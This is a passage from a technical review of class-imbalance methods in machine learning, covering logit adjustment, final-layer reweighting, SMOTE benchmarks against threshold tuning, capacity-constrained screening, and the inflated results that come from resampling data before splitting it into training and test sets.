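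Natural features with a rebalanced final layer did best overall. Retraining the features as well lowered accuracy in every group, which suggests that balanced sampling damages them. Rescaling the final layer's coefficients without retraining anything gave 49.4% accuracy. So the natural features contained much of the information needed to recognise rare classes, but the original final layer used it poorly.

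Later work supports this split but finds limits to it. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) describes a second study that reached the same conclusions, and a third that found a mismatch between natural features and a rebalanced final layer. The experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggests that natural training also has to run long enough to learn the rare classes, if it learns them last. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found that 90 passes were too few on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. With 200 passes, the accuracy of the rescaled version rose from 65.6% to 69.3%.

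These networks had hundreds or thousands of classes, which probably made them learn detailed features. A detector that groups all negatives under one label gets much less information from its labels, so training on the natural class distribution may not produce equally good features for it.

The gain also depends on the test set being balanced. In the table, retraining the final layer lowers accuracy on the common classes by 4.4 percentage points. If 80% of images in deployment came from the common classes, 18% from the middle group and 2% from the rare ones, the original network would get 59.6% right and the retrained one 58.1%. The 5.1-point gain on the balanced test set would become a 1.5-point loss. Image benchmarks for rare classes usually have balanced test sets, so their rankings can reverse when classes are imbalanced in deployment.

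### Logit adjustment

Developers can also rebalance the final layer with simple arithmetic. The layer gives each class *y* a logit *f*ᵧ, and the class's probability is proportional to e^(*f*ᵧ). If these probabilities are right for the training ratio, dividing each by the class's share πᵧ of the training data and rescaling gives the probabilities for a balanced population. For the logits, this means a subtraction:

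$$f_y^{\text{balanced}}(x)=f_y(x)-\log\pi_y$$

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) shows that choosing the class with the highest adjusted logit minimises balanced error, the average of the classes' error rates. The adjustment is prior correction with a balanced population as the target.

The developer can instead make the adjustment during training, by adding log πᵧ to each logit inside the loss:

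$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)+\log\pi_y}}{\sum_{k}e^{f_k(x)+\log\pi_k}}$$

The added terms account for the class shares, so the network only needs to learn the rest. At deployment, the developer leaves out the terms and uses the network's own logits, which are already balanced. Menon and colleagues compared both versions with standard training on long-tailed image datasets, whose classes range from very large to very small. The table gives the balanced error in percent.

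| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Log shares subtracted afterwards | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Log shares added in training | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

The training version is slightly better here, but it has the same weakness as class weights. A fixed number added to the logits becomes negligible as they grow, so Mor and Carmon point out that very long training ends at the ordinary largest-margin boundary. Subtracting the log shares after training avoids this, but the subtraction is too small if the network is overconfident, because its logits are too large. On CIFAR-10, subtracting a tuned multiple of the log shares lowered the error further, from 22.6% to 19.1%.

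*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class shares in the training data with those implied by the model's predictions, since the two can differ. This raised the accuracy of Kang and colleagues' retrained classifier from 49.6% to 50.1% on ImageNet-LT and from 71.2% to 72.6% on iNaturalist, so retraining had not removed all the bias.

Developers shouldn't combine both versions of logit adjustment, or either version with balanced sampling, because that corrects for the class shares twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested logit adjustment together with balanced sampling on 100 classes of images. Overall accuracy was 47.2% with logit adjustment alone, 45.8% with balanced sampling alone and 45.0% with both. The combination helped the rarest classes but lowered accuracy on the common ones to 48.7%, from 62.4% with logit adjustment alone.

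A detector for a skewed field needs a further step, because balanced error is rarely what its users care about. The developer has to add the log-odds of the field's base rate to the balanced log-odds. Suppose 5% of the training cases were positive, the base rate in the field is 0.5%, and the network gives a case a 60% probability of being positive:

| Population | Change in log-odds | Log-odds | Probability |
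|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, 5% positive | | 0.41 | 60% |
| Balanced | +2.94 | 3.35 | 97% |
| Field, 0.5% positive | −5.29 | −1.94 | 13% |

A developer who stops at the balanced row would flag this case with near certainty, although seven out of eight such cases in deployment are negative. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes SADE, a method for when the class ratio in deployment is unknown. It trains several sub-networks for different class ratios and combines them without test labels.

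Logit adjustment also assumes prior shift. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) warns that this assumption can fail for rare classes even when conditions in the field haven't changed, because a network trained on few examples generalises poorly to new ones. The features of new positives then differ from those of the training positives.

### Weights for the final layer alone

Retraining only the final layer adjusts far fewer parameters, so the layer often can't fit all the labels, and class weights still work. The usual weight for positives is the number of negatives per positive. *Thumb on the Scale* derives the correct weight for a layer with a substantial number of features per retraining example. Such a layer overfits the few positives more than the negatives, so equal error rates on new cases require a weight larger than the usual one.

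The theory assumes two bell-shaped classes with the same spread and a squared-error loss. If π is the share of positives and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight that equalises the error rates is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The left-hand term is the usual weight, and the rest grows with δ. If δ is at least 2π, no weight equalises the errors. With 1% positives, this happens when there are fewer than 50 examples per feature.

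The paper's equations also give the error rates of other approaches. With 20% positives, five examples per feature and class centres four standard deviations apart, they are:

| Treatment of the final layer | Positives missed | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Usual weight, 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Weight from the formula, 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Negatives discarded until balanced | 9.1% | 9.1% |
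| No weights, threshold moved | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Weighting is clearly better than downsampling, which discards three-quarters of the negatives and so leaves fewer examples per feature. But the larger weight hardly reduces the share of positives missed, and training without weights and then moving the threshold works better than either weight. Unequal weights make the learned direction noisier because the layer depends more on a few examples.

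*Thumb on the Scale* proves that its weight minimises the error on the worse class, assuming that a larger weight always lowers the error on positives. The equations don't always satisfy this assumption. With 10% positives and a δ of 0.15, the formula gives a weight of 33 and both error rates are 7.3%. The usual weight of 9 gives both classes lower error rates, 6.6% and 3.7%.

The larger weight did better in the tests on photographs. One task was to recognise straight hair, which 21% of the faces had. The paper counted only the three dimensions that contained 99% of the variation in the features. With 20 retraining examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8, which led to a much lower error on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are nearly the same, and neither was the best.

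### When features outnumber examples

Mor and Carmon analyse the opposite case, in which a linear classifier has far more features than examples and can fit every label. Their classes are bell-shaped too, with a signal strength *s* that measures how far the class centres stand out from the noise. If the classifier has no constant term and both classes have the same *s*, standard training on *N*₁ positives and *N*₀ negatives misses about this share of new positives:

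$$Q\!\left(\frac{s\sqrt{N_1}}{\sqrt{1+N_0/N_1}}\right)$$

*Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. Adding negatives makes the fraction smaller, so the miss rate rises towards 50%. A classifier that also learns a constant term does worse, missing nearly all positives when the number of features is very large.

With a well-chosen larger margin for positives and a learned constant term, the error rate is instead

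$$Q\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1/N_1+1/N_0}}\right)$$

With 10 positives, 990 negatives and an *s* of 0.6, standard training misses 42% of positives. Discarding negatives until 10 remain reduces this to 9%, while keeping all the data and using the larger margin reduces it to 3%. Mor and Carmon also prove that logit adjustment after training, with a well-chosen offset, does at least as well as the larger margin when the classes have equal signal strength. So undersampling helps a classifier with standard training, but it does no better than a well-tuned margin or threshold.

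The right offset is harder to determine. In this model, when the classifier learns a constant term, the offset should be proportional to the class sizes rather than to their logarithms. Mor and Carmon tested both rules while fine-tuning CLIP, a pretrained image network, on three imbalanced sets of photographs. Their own rule was slightly better on one set and worse on the other two, so developers still need validation data to choose the offset.

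A probe on a frozen language model is a new final layer on pretrained features, and it often has more features than training examples. With 4,096 activations as features and 2,000 labelled examples, a linear probe can almost always fit every label, so the effect of class weights will fade during training unless the developer penalises large coefficients or stops early. If the examples were balanced and the base rate in deployment is 0.1%, a case needs a score above 0.999 to be more likely positive than negative. An overfitted probe can easily give negatives scores that high, so the developer should set the threshold using held-out negatives from deployment.

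## Whether balancing helps strong classifiers

The strongest evidence for balancing comes from the largest comparison of oversampling methods. Kovács (2019), in *An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques*, tested 85 methods on 104 imbalanced datasets with four learners: nearest neighbours, a support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree and a small neural network. Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE raised the mean ROC-AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for the SVM and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree. It also raised the average for all four learners on each of the four scores that Kovács used.

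A shifted threshold can't explain these gains, because ROC-AUC is calculated across all thresholds. The gains also seem to contradict the clinical studies, in which balancing seldom improved how well models ranked patients.

The choice of oversampling method mattered much less than whether to oversample at all. For each learner, the best of the 85 methods beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009. In *Ranking*, part of the documentation for Kovács's smote-variants software, the overall winner has a mean ROC-AUC of 0.903 and the method that came first on ROC-AUC has 0.904.

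However, the benchmark included no strong ensembles, such as gradient boosting, and didn't compare oversampling with class weights or a tuned threshold. It therefore can't show whether a developer who uses a stronger classifier still needs to balance the training data.

### Seven classifiers on 73 datasets

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, added LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, three strong ensembles of boosted trees. They started with Kovács's datasets and 24 others. They removed 48 on which CatBoost already had a ROC-AUC above 0.99, because balancing could hardly improve on that, and seven more for technical reasons. On the remaining 73, they trained seven classifiers with and without five kinds of oversampling, using seven random splits of each dataset.

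The table shows their averages for SMOTE, with all settings chosen on validation data. The SVM produced only labels in the F1 tests, so it had no threshold to tune.

| Classifier | ROC-AUC, no balancing | ROC-AUC, SMOTE | F1 at 0.5, no balancing | F1 at 0.5, SMOTE | F1, tuned threshold, no balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| SVM | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.366 | 0.483 | – |
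| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| AdaBoost | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.454 | 0.487 | 0.482 |
| LightGBM | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.504 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

SMOTE helped the weaker classifiers rank cases better, as Kovács had found. For XGBoost the gain was no larger than the variation between random splits, and CatBoost did not improve. Switching to CatBoost without balancing also raised ROC-AUC more than any kind of oversampling did for any of the other six classifiers.

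When Elor and Averbuch-Elor instead chose the settings that did best on the test data, as Kovács had done, all four SMOTE-type methods clearly improved every classifier, including XGBoost and CatBoost.

Some of that improvement is probably luck. Each classifier had four configurations, and SMOTE had four possible numbers of neighbours and five class ratios. That makes 80 ways to run a classifier with SMOTE and four ways to run it without. Suppose all of them were equally good and their test scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 80 would then score about 0.014 higher than the best of four, on average. Real configurations share the same data, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes SMOTE's advantage from having more settings smaller but doesn't remove it.

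Elor and Averbuch-Elor accept that someone with experience of similar data might know good settings in advance, but they can't tell how much of the gain that person would keep and how much comes from overfitting the settings to the test data.

### Why weaker learners gain more

Elor and Averbuch-Elor do not explain the difference between weak and strong classifiers, but their results contain some clues. They prove that a model that predicts the true probabilities has the highest possible expected ROC-AUC, if the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Most modern classifiers are trained to estimate those probabilities by minimising the log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily and treats both classes alike. Of the seven classifiers, CatBoost had both the lowest log loss and the highest ROC-AUC. The closer a classifier gets to the true probabilities on the natural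 data, the less balancing can improve its ranking.

The effect of balancing on CatBoost looks much like the constant shift in log-odds that Bayes' rule predicts. SMOTE lowered CatBoost's log loss on positives by 19% and raised it on negatives by 44%, while ROC-AUC hardly changed.

Balancing can help weaker classifiers, though perhaps for different reasons in each case. Copying positives raised the neural network's ROC-AUC from 0.673 to 0.797, nearly as much as SMOTE did, so most of the network's gain seems to come from training on positives more often. Copying did not help the decision tree (0.790 before, 0.789 after), but SMOTE did. This fits the earlier explanation of why synthetic points suit a single tree better than copies do.

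XGBoost and CatBoost combine hundreds of trees, which may let them form a smooth boundary around the positives without synthetic points. That can't be the whole explanation, because LightGBM works in much the same way and still gained 0.011.

### Balancing or moving the threshold

Tuning the decision threshold can raise F1 as much as balancing does. With the threshold at 0.5, SMOTE raised CatBoost's F1 from 0.444 to 0.529, but tuning the threshold on validation data raised it to 0.532 without balancing. Balancing seems to help every classifier when F1 is measured only at 0.5, but this comparison misses the gain available from tuning the threshold.

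The two approaches worked about equally well for every classifier from the decision tree to CatBoost. The neural network did better with SMOTE, as expected, since its ranking had also improved. For XGBoost and CatBoost at the fixed threshold, simple copying worked about as well as SMOTE.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend tuning the threshold because it takes less computing than resampling. A developer can train one model and try many thresholds on its scores, whereas each resampling setting requires training a new model. If the goal changes from F1 to another metric, the developer can keep the model and change only the threshold.

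### What G-mean rewards

For their 2026 review, Intharah and colleagues ran a benchmark that also included class weights. They used 110 two-class datasets and six learners: a decision tree, nearest neighbours, logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest and gradient boosting. They fitted every resampling method and tuned every threshold on the training data only. SMOTE could run on 106 of the datasets, which gives 636 dataset-learner pairs.

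One of their measures was G-mean, the geometric mean of the success rates on the two classes:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}$$

SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the pairs by G-mean, but in only 61.8% by F1, 49.7% by ROC-AUC and 34.3% by PR-AUC. It worsened the Brier score in 74% of the pairs.

The large advantage on G-mean is consistent with a shifted threshold. Suppose a detector catches 30% of positives and flags 1% of negatives, and lowering its threshold raises these rates to 80% and 15%. Its G-mean rises from 0.54 to 0.82. At a base rate of 1%, its precision, which G-mean doesn't measure, falls from 23% to 5%.

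Intharah and colleagues show that balancing can give a classifier exactly the threshold that maximizes G-mean. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, that threshold lies midway between the two class means, which is where a classifier trained on balanced data places it by default. Balancing can therefore maximize G-mean even if the classifier has learned nothing new about the classes.

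The next table gives each alternative's median difference from SMOTE for the two strong learners, over 34 families of related datasets. A positive number means the alternative did better.

| Alternative to SMOTE | G-mean, random forest | G-mean, gradient boosting | PR-AUC, random forest | PR-AUC, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling, threshold 0.5 | −0.046 | −0.042 | +0.006 | 0.000 |
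| Class weights | +0.002 | −0.001 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Copying positives | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| No resampling, tuned threshold | +0.039 | +0.040 | +0.006 | 0.000 |

A tuned threshold gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did, and class weights did about as well as SMOTE. The comparison somewhat favours the tuned threshold, because Intharah and colleagues tuned it to maximise G-mean and left the SMOTE models at 0.5. A SMOTE model with its own tuned threshold might have matched that G-mean, but it was unlikely to exceed it, since SMOTE didn't improve the ranking.

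At the default threshold, SMOTE raised the G-mean only about half as much as tuning did. This is consistent with the clinical data, where SMOTE shifted the probabilities of some boosted trees by much less than full balancing should.

In a further test on 42 tasks, gradient boosting had the same median PR-AUC with SMOTE as with no resampling, but the results varied by dataset. SMOTE was better by more than 0.01 in 10 of 30 dataset families and worse by more than 0.01 in 5. So SMOTE may well help on a particular dataset, and a developer can find out by testing it there.

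The main benchmark used each learner's default settings, which could have biased the comparison. When Intharah and colleagues tuned one setting per learner on 30 of the datasets, SMOTE still didn't improve ROC-AUC for the random forest or gradient boosting. The tuned random forest's PR-AUC was 0.012 higher without SMOTE.

They also tried TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on synthetic tables that predicts the labels of a new table without further training. It ranked cases better than the random forest and gradient boosting did. Adding SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, a clearer loss than the older learners showed.

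### Why new methods almost always win

Many papers report improvements on SMOTE, which is odd if SMOTE adds so little to a strong learner. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies, 69 of which propose a method. In 68 of those 69, the authors rank their own method best overall. But a method that wins in its own paper ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it.

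One reason is that in 35 of the 71 studies, researchers chose the reported configuration, or the amount of resampling, by looking at results on the evaluation data. Only nine studies tuned their settings within the training data or on separate datasets. One method can also get far more chances at a lucky result than another. The paper introducing one variant, G-SMOTE, reports the best of 294 configurations of that method but only the best of two for SMOTE.

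Intharah and colleagues chose these studies by hand, favouring influential ones. In a random sample of the wider literature, fewer papers selected settings this way. Still, the practice rose from 36% before 2010 to 54% since 2021 among the studies they examined.

Another reason is the choice of baselines. Only one study compared its method with ordinary class weights, and three compared theirs with a moved decision threshold. Even training without resampling has become less common as a baseline, falling from 86% of the studies before 2010 to 54% since 2021. The choice of metric also matters, since 41 studies reported G-mean, on which nearly any form of balancing looks good.

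The one exception among the 69 is a preprint by Yadav and Vijay, the only researchers to register their protocol in advance. They found their new method no better than class weights, copying or no resampling.

Intharah and colleagues also tried to reproduce some of the gains. They had AI agents program five methods that lacked usable public code, working from the papers' descriptions. Two of the five implementations didn't match the published results. A third, FW-SMOTE, beat SMOTE only when its configuration was chosen by its performance on the test data. With the random forest and gradient boosting, none of nine SMOTE variants differed from plain SMOTE by more than 0.002 in median ROC-AUC or PR-AUC.

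### Where balancing still helps

Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend oversampling when developers have to use a weak learner, for example because they need a single tree that people can read, or when they can't change the threshold of an old system. For a strong classifier with a fixed threshold, they suggest copying positive examples, since SMOTE was no more effective.

The case for balancing is also stronger when there are several classes, because no single threshold can correct for all of them. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, compared more than 40 methods, most of them using XGBoost, on 57 datasets, 23 of which had more than two classes. On these multiclass datasets, SMOTE had the highest F1 averaged over the classes, but its 75.84% was only slightly above plain XGBoost's 74.63% and almost identical to the 75.83% reached with class weights.

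On the 34 two-class datasets, plain XGBoost did much worse than the best methods. Its F1 was 60.9%, compared with 73.9% for the self-paced ensemble, which trains on a series of undersampled sets, and 73.0% for XGBoost with a weighted loss. Methods that only resample the data averaged 60.8%, no better than plain XGBoost.

Liu and Luo found that no method was best overall and that the ranking depended heavily on the measure. UnderBagging, which averages models trained on undersampled data, had the highest G-mean (89.3%, against 67.2% for plain XGBoost), but its F1 was only 61.6%.

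Their comparison doesn't include a tuned threshold, so it can't show how much of the 13-point gain in F1 comes from better learning. Some of the gain probably has another source, since Elor and Averbuch-Elor raised XGBoost's F1 from 0.436 to 0.515 by tuning the threshold alone, although they measured F1 only for the positive class.

When positives are very scarce, the threshold is hard to tune, because a validation set with ten positives can measure recall only in steps of ten percentage points. Setting the threshold at the base rate avoids this problem if the model's probabilities are roughly right.

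There is also some evidence that resampling helps more when positives are this scarce. According to Intharah and colleagues, Sakho and colleagues found that training without rebalancing was competitive on most of 13 datasets, but one of their modified versions of SMOTE gave promising results once they had artificially made the positives rarer. In Liu and Luo's benchmark, ensembles did best on two-class datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, but their F1 scores typically varied by nine or ten points between random splits. Ordinary SMOTE can't run with its default five neighbours unless the training set has at least six positives.

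*Balancing the Scales* compares SMOTE, class weights and tuned thresholds across 15 models and 30 datasets. It too reports large differences between datasets and advises developers to test several approaches.

### When people can check only so many cases

Sometimes the number of cases that people can check determines the threshold. In *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) give the example of a screening programme that can do at most fifty follow-up MRI scans a day. They prove that the best rule is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, with the cutoff set so that the flags just fill the capacity. This rule is best because the probability of illness rises with the likelihood ratio, so the scans go to the people most likely to be ill.

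They also prove that an ordinary classifier would use this same rule if the base rate were different. Balancing the training data also changes the base rate, but a 50:50 ratio is unrelated to the number of scans available. The right adjustment can be derived from that number.

To compare classifiers, Fraiman and Fraiman propose a capacity-adjusted detection rate. It equals the true positive rate if the classifier stays within capacity. Otherwise, it is

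$$M=\text{TPR}\times\frac{\text{number of cases people can check}}{\text{number of cases flagged}}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive and a team can check 200 cases. A balanced model at its default threshold flags 1,000 cases, including 80 of the positives. If the team checks 200 of those at random, it will find about 16 positives, so *M* is 16%. Another model flags 200 cases, including 50 positives, and its *M* is 50% even though its recall is lower.

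The formula assumes the team picks among the flagged cases at random. If the balanced model also provides scores, the team can check the 200 highest-scoring cases and may find as many positives as with the other model. Fraiman and Fraiman report that classifiers with a capacity limit did substantially better than SMOTE on Taiwanese data about credit card defaults. Any part of that advantage that comes from the SMOTE model flagging too many cases would disappear if the team checked its highest-scoring cases first.

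Selecting the highest-scoring cases may not be the best method, because a model trained for another objective may rank cases poorly near the cutoff. Fraiman and Fraiman therefore built the limit on how many cases can be selected into the training of an SVM, which worked better than adjusting the threshold afterwards. Balancing could also improve or harm the top of the ranking without much effect on ROC-AUC. A team that can check 200 cases should compare models by how many positives each one puts in its top 200, on test data with the natural class ratio.

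## Resampling before the data are split

A fair test of a resampling method needs test cases that played no part in training and that have the natural class ratio. Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it violates both conditions, because information from the test cases leaks into the training set and the test set becomes balanced. The scores can then be nearly perfect even when the features are pure noise.

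### Two neighbouring positives

Suppose A, at (2, 4), and B, at (6, 2), are neighbouring positives. The real case closest to B is a negative at (6, 3). A researcher runs SMOTE on the whole dataset, and it places two synthetic positives on the line between A and B, at (5.6, 2.2) and (2.4, 3.8). The random split then puts A, the negative and the first synthetic point in the training set, and B and the second synthetic point in the test set.

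A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case now gets both test positives right. B is 0.45 from the first synthetic point, which SMOTE made from B, and A is 0.45 from the second.

If the researcher splits the data first, SMOTE can't use B to generate synthetic cases. Unless another training positive lies near B, the nearest training case is the negative, 1 unit away, and the classifier labels B negative. Recall on these cases drops from 100% to zero, although the classifier and the real data are the same.

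Such overlaps are common. If 80% of cases go into the training set, the probability that both parents of a synthetic point are in that set is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The other 36% of synthetic training points have at least one parent in the test set. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) measured a share of about 36% on a dataset of telephone customers.

Copying positives before the split leaks test data into training even more reliably. If each positive appears nine times after balancing and half the data go into the test set, nearly every test positive has an exact copy in training. The chance that all eight of its other copies also land in the test set is about 0.4%.

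### Leakage and the changed test ratio

Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, ran simulations that make it possible to separate the two distortions. They generated 1,000 cases with ten random features and 10% positives, with no real difference between the classes, so the true ROC-AUC is 0.5. They trained decision trees on half the cases, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

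| Method | Order | Positives found | Negatives flagged | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Split first | 50% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Undersampling | Resample first | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copying | Split first | 23% | 23% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Copying | Resample first | 84% | 32% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| SMOTE | Split first | 38% | 38% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| SMOTE | Resample first | 77% | 38% | 0.74 | 0.71 |

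Undersampling before the split triples F1 without changing the error rates or ROC-AUC. The whole increase comes from balancing the test set, which raises precision from 10% to 50%. Random undersampling doesn't copy or mix cases, so no case ends up in both the training set and the test set.

Copying positives before the split causes leakage, because copies of the same example can land in both the training and test sets, and it also changes the test set's class ratio. With the error rates in the table, F1 would be 0.36 if the test set still had 10% positives. Leakage therefore raises F1 from 0.14 to 0.36, and the changed ratio raises it further to 0.78.

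Leakage can inflate any metric, while the changed class ratio in the test set inflates only metrics that depend on it, such as precision, F1 and PR-AUC. A balanced test set can also hide the miscalibration caused by balancing the training data, because both sets have the same class ratio.

Each distortion's contribution depends on the classifier. Roy's dataset covers 7,043 customers, 26.5% of whom cancelled their contracts. Running SMOTE before the split instead of after raised the average F1 of ten classifiers from 0.58 to 0.84, and Roy attributes the increase to SMOTE building new points from test cases.

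For logistic regression, however, the changed class ratio explains most of the rise in F1 from 0.63 to 0.78. Its accuracy and F1 when the data were split before resampling imply a true positive rate of about 79% and a false positive rate of about 26%, which would give an F1 of about 0.77 on balanced data without any leakage. The same rough calculation gives about 0.7 for the random forest, but its F1 reached 0.86. Unlike logistic regression, a random forest can memorise the small region around a synthetic point.

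Roy found no such increase with class weights. Because class weights add no cases, the only step before the split in that comparison was rescaling the features, which did little harm.

Blagus and Lusa warn that undersampling can cause leakage when it chooses which negatives to keep by their similarity to other cases. One study grouped negatives into clusters before cross-validation and reported accuracy 22 percentage points higher than with random undersampling. Blagus and Lusa consider that result invalid, because negatives from a single cluster resemble each other and are easier to classify.

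### Fifteen sets of medical scans

Radiomics predicts diagnoses or outcomes from hundreds of measurements of a medical scan. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) measured the effect of this order on 15 public datasets with 51 to 922 patients each. The classes were only mildly imbalanced, with at most four cases of the larger class for each case of the smaller one.

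Demircioğlu used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. He repeated it 30 times with resampling before the split and 30 times with resampling after it, then compared the best model from each order.

| Method | Largest increase in ROC-AUC | Largest decrease in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, SMOTE and related methods | 0.343 | 0.184 |
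| Random undersampling and Tomek links | 0.042 | 0.043 |

A Tomek link is a pair of cases from different classes that are each other's nearest neighbours. Undersampling with Tomek links removes the case in each pair that belongs to the larger class. For the oversampling methods, the error grew with the imbalance because a more imbalanced dataset needs more synthetic cases. Two variants of SMOTE produced a large error even on nearly balanced data because they always generate new cases.

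Demircioğlu also simulated data with two random features and random labels. The ROC-AUC was about 0.5, as it should be, when SMOTE was applied after the split, but reached 0.90 when it was applied before. The classifier was a support vector machine set to fit very small regions, so the 0.90 is close to a worst case.

This error can mislead researchers who compare resampling methods. In a study of thyroid cancer, only 212 of 9,738 patients had lung metastases, and the researchers resampled the data before training. They reported a ROC-AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu suggests that the difference is mostly bias, because the error affects undersampling relatively little.

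### Predicting preterm birth

The best-documented case concerns a public dataset of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, each from a different pregnancy. Only 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 24 machine-learning studies that used these recordings, many with near-perfect results. They judged the evaluation sound in only three. Eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data, and the other ten had different problems, such as testing on a small selected subset.

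Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the methods of all eleven studies. The table gives ROC-AUC for the six that reported it for the full range of recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more synthetic cases around positives with many negative neighbours.

| Classifier and method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling first | Rebuilt, splitting first | No oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
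| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The reproduced methods came close to their published scores only when the data were oversampled before being split. This is strong evidence that oversampling first had inflated those scores, although some missing details of the original methods had to be filled in. When the data were split first, all eleven methods had a ROC-AUC between 0.47 and 0.62. One of the three sound studies had reported a similar value, 0.60.

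Oversampling in the correct order also raised the ROC-AUC in every row. But with only 38 positives, each value is uncertain by several hundredths, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

### How the wrong order picks the wrong method

*Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets* (Santos, Soares and colleagues, 2018) compared oversampling before and after the data are split, using 15 oversampling methods on 86 datasets. When the data were split first, which is the correct order, copying minority-class examples had an average test ROC-AUC of 0.855 and ranked 13th of 16 options (the 15 methods and no oversampling). When oversampling came first, copying was among the best methods, with an average of at least 0.938.

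Resampling before the split also hides overfitting. Developers often check for overfitting by looking for a large gap between training and test scores. The gap in ROC-AUC was 0.097 for copying and 0.087 for SMOTE when the data were split first, but only 0.018 and 0.023 when they were resampled first. Copying positives within clusters had the largest gap of any method when the data were split first and the smallest when they were resampled first.

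Researchers disagree about which datasets are most affected. Blagus and Lusa found less bias on large datasets. Santos and colleagues found no relation between the bias and either dataset size or imbalance, but the bias was smaller when the classes were easy to separate. That makes sense, because if a classifier's ROC-AUC is 0.98 without the bias, the bias can add at most 0.02.

Oversampling before the split can inflate performance estimates even on a large dataset if the classifier can memorise small regions. Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with five random features and labelled 10% of the cases positive at random. The ROC-AUC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split and 0.48 when they applied it afterwards.

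### When resampling also removes hard test cases

Some methods also clean the data after oversampling. SMOTE-ENN, for example, adds synthetic positives and then deletes every case whose label differs from those of at least two of its three nearest neighbours. If researchers do this before splitting the data, they also delete ambiguous cases that would have ended up in the test set, which makes the test easier even for a model that can't memorise anything.

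Resampling before the split may have contributed to a published accuracy of 99% for predicting heart disease from a US health survey. In *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026) found that Iacobescu and colleagues had applied SMOTE-ENN to all 306,939 records before splitting them. The best-performing classifier labelled each case by a vote among only the two nearest training cases, so near-copies of test cases in the training data could easily have raised its accuracy.

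In Eltawil and colleagues' rebuilt analysis, this classifier was 92% accurate when the data were resampled before the split and 77% accurate when they were split first. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 85% to 68%. Memorised copies are unlikely to explain such a large drop in logistic regression, so much of it is probably due to the cleaned and rebalanced test set.

Only about 8% of the people in the survey had heart disease, so a model that always predicted no heart disease would be about 92% accurate, more accurate than any of the four corrected models.

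### How common the mistake is

Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies applying SMOTE or other existing resampling methods to a practical problem resample before the split. They randomly drew 300 of the 14,738 records of such studies in their literature search, 100 from each of three periods. They sought the full text of 50 from each period and obtained 116 in total, of which 110 were confirmed as applications. AI agents coded the papers, and Intharah and colleagues checked a sample of the codes.

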